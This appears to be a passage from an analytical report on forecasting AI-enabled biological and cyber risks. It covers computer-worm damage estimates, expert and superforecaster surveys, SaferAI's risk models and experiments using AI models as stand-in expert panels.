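Both groups expected models to reach the virologists' score after 2030, but models reached it almost immediately. Both also expected models to more than double beginners' success rate in the laboratory, but the rate didn't rise. The belief that models with a high score on the virology test can also help in a laboratory would explain both mistakes. Someone who believes this will expect the high score to come late, because practical skill is hard to acquire, and will expect models to give practical help once they reach that score.

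A virologist who can diagnose other people's failed experiments on paper has nearly always spent years at the bench, so a test of this skill is a fair sign of what else she can do. A language model learned the skill from text, and can have it without being able to see what a beginner is doing wrong or notice what the beginner has left out of a question. Specialists were as likely as superforecasters to misjudge this, because their experience of skilled people misled them.

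AI companies can also measure a test score within hours and train models to raise it, but measuring practical help is slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR's account proposes running such trials about twice a year, partly to check whether the quick tests are still informative.

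The forecasters may have overcorrected after seeing the results. They predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of beginners with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that many beginners failed because of errors that newer models no longer make, the true figure could already be well above the 2026 forecast.

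Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. A repeat of the same size could not settle the question, because in a group of 77 the difference between 7% and 11% is three people. A useful repeat would need several hundred participants, or would need to measure how far people get instead of how many finish.

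## Cyber threats from language models

Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, and defenders soon learn which ones succeeded, so forecasts about AI and cybercrime should be easier to check than forecasts about AI and epidemics.

The largest cyberattacks are rare, and the records of them are poor. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed the history of one of the most damaging kinds, the worm, a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The best dataset they found lists 17 worms since 1998 that hit many companies and that at least one public source blamed for more than $800 million of damage. Thirteen of them struck before 2005. Between 2009 and 2025, only two worms destroyed or scrambled data and did at least $1 billion of damage: WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017.

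Nobody knows very precisely what the worms cost. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for a worm called SoBig ran from $500 million to $30 billion, and the figure in the dataset is $65 billion. NotPetya is the best studied, but even there the methods that Halstead and Righetti tried gave estimates from $2.6 billion to $17 billion. Assessors of catastrophic cyberattacks have almost as few good cases to work from as assessors of engineered epidemics.

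### A worm in three parts

Halstead and Righetti, both at GovAI, asked how much more damage worms like these would do if AI made the hardest part of building one easy. Righetti had published a model of a lone bioterrorist seven months before the worm report, so he is a generalist. But more than 20 reviewers commented on the report, including cybersecurity specialists.

The events of 2017 suggested that developing the tools was the hardest part of a major cyberattack. The US National Security Agency had secretly developed powerful hacking tools, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them online. Within about two months, North Korea had used them in WannaCry, apparently to extort money, and Russia had used them in NotPetya, which it aimed at Ukraine but which spread far more widely. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.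 WannaCry could have done much more damage, but it contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

They call the hardest component an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that uses a software flaw. An elite one needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker deep control of the machine, and works on more than ten million systems. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one. There are enough hackers that the price would collapse if individuals could make them. The remaining work isn't trivial either, because no individual or criminal gang seems to have turned the leaked tools into a comparable worm before most owners had updated their machines.

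Their risk model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states, and multiplies three quantities for each class:

expected damage = willingness × capability × damage per attack

Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm within a year if able to. Capability is the chance that a member of the class could build one. If pᵢ is willingness times capability for class i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

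1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves, taking an upper limit of about $150 billion from scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's. They didn't ask their survey respondents about the damage because estimating it depends more on economics than on knowledge of computer security.

### Who would release one

For willingness and capability they ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight specialists answered in the summer of 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four specialists answered a second wave that winter. Respondents read a 16-page briefing that left out the analysts' own numbers. All three sets of estimates agreed that individual hackers would almost certainly be willing and almost certainly weren't able. They disagreed about everyone else. These are the second wave's medians and the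 analysts' own figures, with "able" combining the exploit and the rest of the work:

| Attackers | Willing: specialists | Willing: superforecasters | Willing: analysts | Able: specialists | Able: superforecasters | Able: analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 60% | 90% | 4% | 0.05% | 12.5% | 2% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 57% | 18% | 4% | 15% | 67% | 33% |
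| States such as the US, China and Russia | 35% | 5% | 3% | 92% | 94% | 95% |

Putting these medians through the formula gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 38% for the specialists, 26% for the superforecasters and 4% for the analysts. This is cruder than the simulation Halstead and Righetti ran, but it shows that by broad agreement on the size of the risk they mean agreement to within about a factor of ten. The specialists and superforecasters have fairly similar totals but disagree about the likely source. The specialists expect the worm to come from a leading state (32%), while the superforecasters think a criminal group (11%) or a country like North Korea (12%) is more likely.

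Respondents thought that an AI company's safeguards on its model would mainly stop less skilled attackers, so the safeguards would do little about the danger that the specialists had in mind.

The analysts base their low figures mostly on motive. Criminals want money, and a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention worldwide. In 2008 a Ukrainian gang built the Conficker worm, which infected about ten million machines, but never used it for a major attack because it had become too notorious. States have been able to build such worms for decades, but in 26 years only one leading state, Russia, has released a destructive one, NotPetya, which also harmed Russia itself. That record suggests a probability of about 4% a year.

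Some of the agreement on totals comes from the study's design. All three sets of estimates used the analysts' damage figures. The analysts also adjusted their estimates of what criminal groups and middle-ranking states can do to match the survey, because they had little evidence of their own. The specialists' column gives the median estimate of four people, some of whom may also have commented on earlier drafts.

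### What AI would add

To estimate AI's effect, respondents assumed that a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best models let 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, develop elite exploits. They also assumed that anyone could download those models, which had no safeguards. Under these assumptions, the median specialist's estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. NotPetya is the only such worm since 2009, and one in 17 years is a base rate of about 6% a year.

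The same people estimated the total damage from all such worms in 2026. Without any further progress in AI, the specialists' median was $15 billion and the superforecasters' was $10 billion. The historical average is about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti call the answers implausible. Assuming $10 billion to $100 billion of damage per large worm, they had calculated from the earlier question that the specialists expected about $2.4 billion a year and the superforecasters about $1 billion. Asking about total damage therefore raised the specialists' estimate about sixfold and the superforecasters' about tenfold. The two groups' estimates were within a factor of 2.5 of each other on both questions.

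A likely cause is the way people handle very small probabilities. Respondents assigned probabilities to ranges of total damage, and the median in both groups was about 0.1% for the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, although the worst scenario from Lloyd's puts damage at $193 billion. That 0.1% adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage, at least as much as worms have cost in an average year. Someone practised in risk arithmetic might have noticed this effect, but the superforecasters gave much the same probability as the specialists.

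The model also has a weakness in treating all members of a class as equally able, so "25% of hackers can write the exploit" becomes a 25% chance that all of them can. If 7% can do the remaining work, which was the superforecasters' median for professional hackers without AI, the model gives a 1.75% chance that the class is able to carry out an attack. But the survey put the number of professional hackers at between 10,000 and 100,000. If a quarter of 10,000 hackers can write the exploit and 7% of those can do the remaining work, about 175 can do both, and an attack is close to certain if even a few are willing. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. Their estimate that AI would add $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year could be too low for this reason.

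### Forecasts that aged in months

The median specialist expected models to pass the 25% test in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though a later chapter of the report gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now say that both forecasts look conservative.

When most respondents answered, models were good at finding flaws in software and bad at exploiting them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 on the same flaws. Mythos also found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. In one test it wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently announced Windows flaws, the first of them 31 minutes after the fix came out. Models have improved further since then.

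None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed fully met their definition. The closest one worked on an operating system that runs on too few machines to qualify. The exploits also came from expert teams with large budgets, whereas the test concerns people of moderate skill. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a model as good as Mythos would pass if anyone could download it without safeguards.

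Models also passed the virology test years before forecasters expected, but their high score did little to help beginners in the lab. There is less reason to expect such a gap between test scores and practical help in hacking, because the work happens on a computer and the model can do much of it directly. Still, nobody seems to have run the study the question describes.

The survey also asked what companies should do about a model like this. The median answers in both groups favoured either keeping the model behind safeguards or giving defenders a four-month head start, rather than releasing it to everyone at once. Individual answers on the size of the benefit varied widely, and several respondents doubted that four months would be enough to fix everything the model found.

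### Why a power grid is different

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, was published in July 2026, the same month as the worm report. It estimates that to cause $100 billion of damage, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which implies a cost of about $143 per person per day. That is 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A ten-thousandth of such a blackout would be about 280,000 people without power for six hours.

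Van der Merwe examined two routes, physical damage to essential equipment and a cascading blackout that attackers prolong. He found no single narrow technical obstacle like the elite exploit on either route. The limit seems to be operational capacity, meaning the people, money, time and infrastructure that a long, complicated operation needs.

Most of the cost of a cyber operation can lie outside the code. The Stuxnet operation, in which the United States and Israel used a worm to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies and replica centrifuges for testing. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates of $3 million to $20 million for the software, at most about 2% of the total.

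The two reports need different kinds of assessor. A company can test whether a model can do the hard step in building a worm, and the result changes the risk estimate a good deal. A test of one skill would reveal much less about an attack on the grid, because the assessor has to judge whether a group could coordinate many skills for months. Grid engineers, intelligence analysts and people who have run large cyber operations would each know part of the answer.

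Nobody can check either estimate against an actual disaster. A senior American energy official warned that the grid offers attackers more targets as it expands, but the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

### Nine models from SaferAI

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, took on more of the field. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models in December 2025, which include ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's data until the victim pays) and the disruption of infrastructure. One of the report's authors was Adam Swanda, who had argued with Lukošiūtė that capability tests miss how attackers behave. The method has six steps:

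1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of attackers, targets and methods.
2. Split each into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, from reports of real attacks.
4. Pick an indicator of what AI can do. SaferAI used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking tasks.
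5. Estimate how each factor would change at a given score.
6. Draw values at random from the estimated ranges, many times over, and combine them into a range for the yearly damage.

To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into stages from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. It has 14 stages, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. Because the stages are standard, a specialist can compare her estimate with real incidents she has seen, and two analysts working separately will at least be using the same list.

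Small increases in four factors can greatly raise the damage from cyberattacks, because the factors multiply. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly damage is $50 million. If AI raises every factor by only 20%, the damage becomes 1.2⁴ times as large, or about $104 million. Murray and colleagues' results followed this pattern. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the estimated damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

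Four specialists helped to choose the scenarios, and one with the right background checked each model's starting values. Nine took part in a Delphi study, which covered only one of the nine scenarios. Their answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, partly because a probability can't rise above 100%, while the number of attackers could grow by any factor. The answers also varied more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

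For the other eight scenarios, they had AI models play the specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a shortage of people who understand both AI and the danger in question. One human specialist then checked all the AI estimates for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups answered, the AI models' probability estimates were close to the specialists', but their quantity estimates were often much lower. The AI panel's estimate of total risk was therefore lower, and the gap grew as the benchmark task got harder. The AI models were also more certain than the specialists, especially about very capable AI. The specialists' wider ranges seem more sensible there, since nobody has experience of attackers with such systems.

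### Specialists played by AI models

Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling had disagreed about letting language models stand in for experts. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested the idea more thoroughly. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of five AI "experts", such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, all played by the same model. Another copy of the model ran the rounds of the Delphi study.

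The first questions had known answers. A panel saw the scores of all but one of a set of AI agents on a hacking benchmark and estimated the missing score. Panels run on two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between the panels' estimates and the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

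The panels' ranges were less impressive, since they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. The accuracy also came mostly from the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and the benchmark descriptions, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative. So the panels knew which AI systems were strong. That knowledge is useful, but it is little help in predicting how a criminal gang would use one.

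The next comparison was with two groups of specialists who, in a SaferAI study from March 2025, had estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malicious software with help from AI models of increasing ability. On average, GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by 5 points and Claude's by 12.8 points, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's panel must therefore have differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points, so how closely it matched human experts depends on which group it is compared with.

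Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware Delphi. The AI panels again matched the specialists on most probabilities, but they differed on counts of attackers and attempts and gave much lower figures for ransoms. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the models' written reasoning showed that most of the AI experts had multiplied the two when the question asked only about the payment. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the specialists' median. The ability to rerun a reworded question is an advantage of AI panels, since reconvening a human panel to do so is expensive. But Lorenz and Fritz looked for an error because the answer didn't match the human one, and a wrong answer that had matched would probably have gone unnoticed.

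In a third test, on sea level rise from melting ice sheets, the AI panels' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human specialists.

Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security-expert personas with five identical "superforecasters" instructed to emphasize careful probabilities over knowledge of the field. This changed the estimates by 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Claude. In another test, changing the model had about twice as much effect as changing the persona. Telling a model that it is a malware analyst evidently doesn't give it a malware analyst's knowledge. An official who commissioned one AI panel of specialists and another of generalists from the same model would get mostly the same judgment from both.

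The main objection to this approach is that an AI panel can agree with people and still be wrong. A panel that perfectly reproduced the human forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial would have been just as wrong as the humans were. Lorenz and Fritz accept that no ground truth exists for the quantities that matter most and that their tests can't deliver final proof. They present the tests as conditions that any reliable method must meet, and they recommend extra scrutiny for open-ended counts and distant dates, which are the estimates officials most need help with.

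### A benchmark that rose faster than expected

SaferAI's method requires a forecast of the score AI will reach, and people have made such forecasts before. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, analysed the 421 replies. The Cybench score was 35% at the time. The median forecast was 62%, a rise of 27 points, but the score reached 82%, a rise of 47 points.

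As a group, the respondents were neither superforecasters nor cybersecurity specialists. Most had some experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. One would expect such a group to overestimate progress. On three other benchmarks, their median forecast was too high for programming but almost exactly right for machine learning research and difficult mathematics.

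Epoch AI suggests two reasons why the forecasts for Cybench were too low. Some respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Forecasting training warns against the first mistake. Knowledge of hacking wouldn't have corrected the second, which was about how companies behave.

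The result also creates a problem for SaferAI's models. A score of 82% is close to the benchmark's ceiling, and once systems reach it, the models cannot distinguish a dangerous system from a much more dangerous one. The models' estimates for AI that can reliably do every task in the benchmarks were well above those for the AI of 2025. Researchers will have to find harder tests and ask the specialists for new estimates.

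### How much the specialists added

In the worm study, only the estimates of how often a major worm appears without further help from AI can be checked against the historical record. Over the 17 years since 2009, the specialists' figures imply about six years with a major worm, the superforecasters' about four, and the analysts' fewer than one. There was one such year, 2017, when both worms appeared. On this evidence, the analysts did better than the specialists.

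The comparison isn't fair, however. Halstead and Righetti worked out their figures from the same record, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. The four specialists may have been thinking about the world of 2026, with a long war in Europe and more states that can build such tools. Where there was no record, the analysts largely deferred to the survey. Specialists also checked the starting values in SaferAI's models and caught problems that an outsider might have missed. A generalist with access to specialists seems able to produce an estimate at least as defensible as theirs, but nobody has shown that a generalist could do it without them.

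The survey can't provide the missing test because neither of its two scenarios describes 2026. One assumed that AI would not improve after 2025, and the other assumed that a study had already shown the 25% result. Nobody will be able to score the survey's forecasts properly, even once the year's damage is known.

Common attacks are better suited than rare ones to comparing specialists with generalists. Each year, researchers could ask a team of specialists and a team of analysts with specialist advisers the same questions about the next year's ransomware payments, phishing complaints or break-ins to hospital computer systems. SaferAI's method paper says that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, somebody should review the model. It also notes that little data exists on harm that people can trace directly to AI. Until victims and police record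 whether attackers used language models, a rise in the totals will show that attacks are getting worse, but not which team was right about AI's role.
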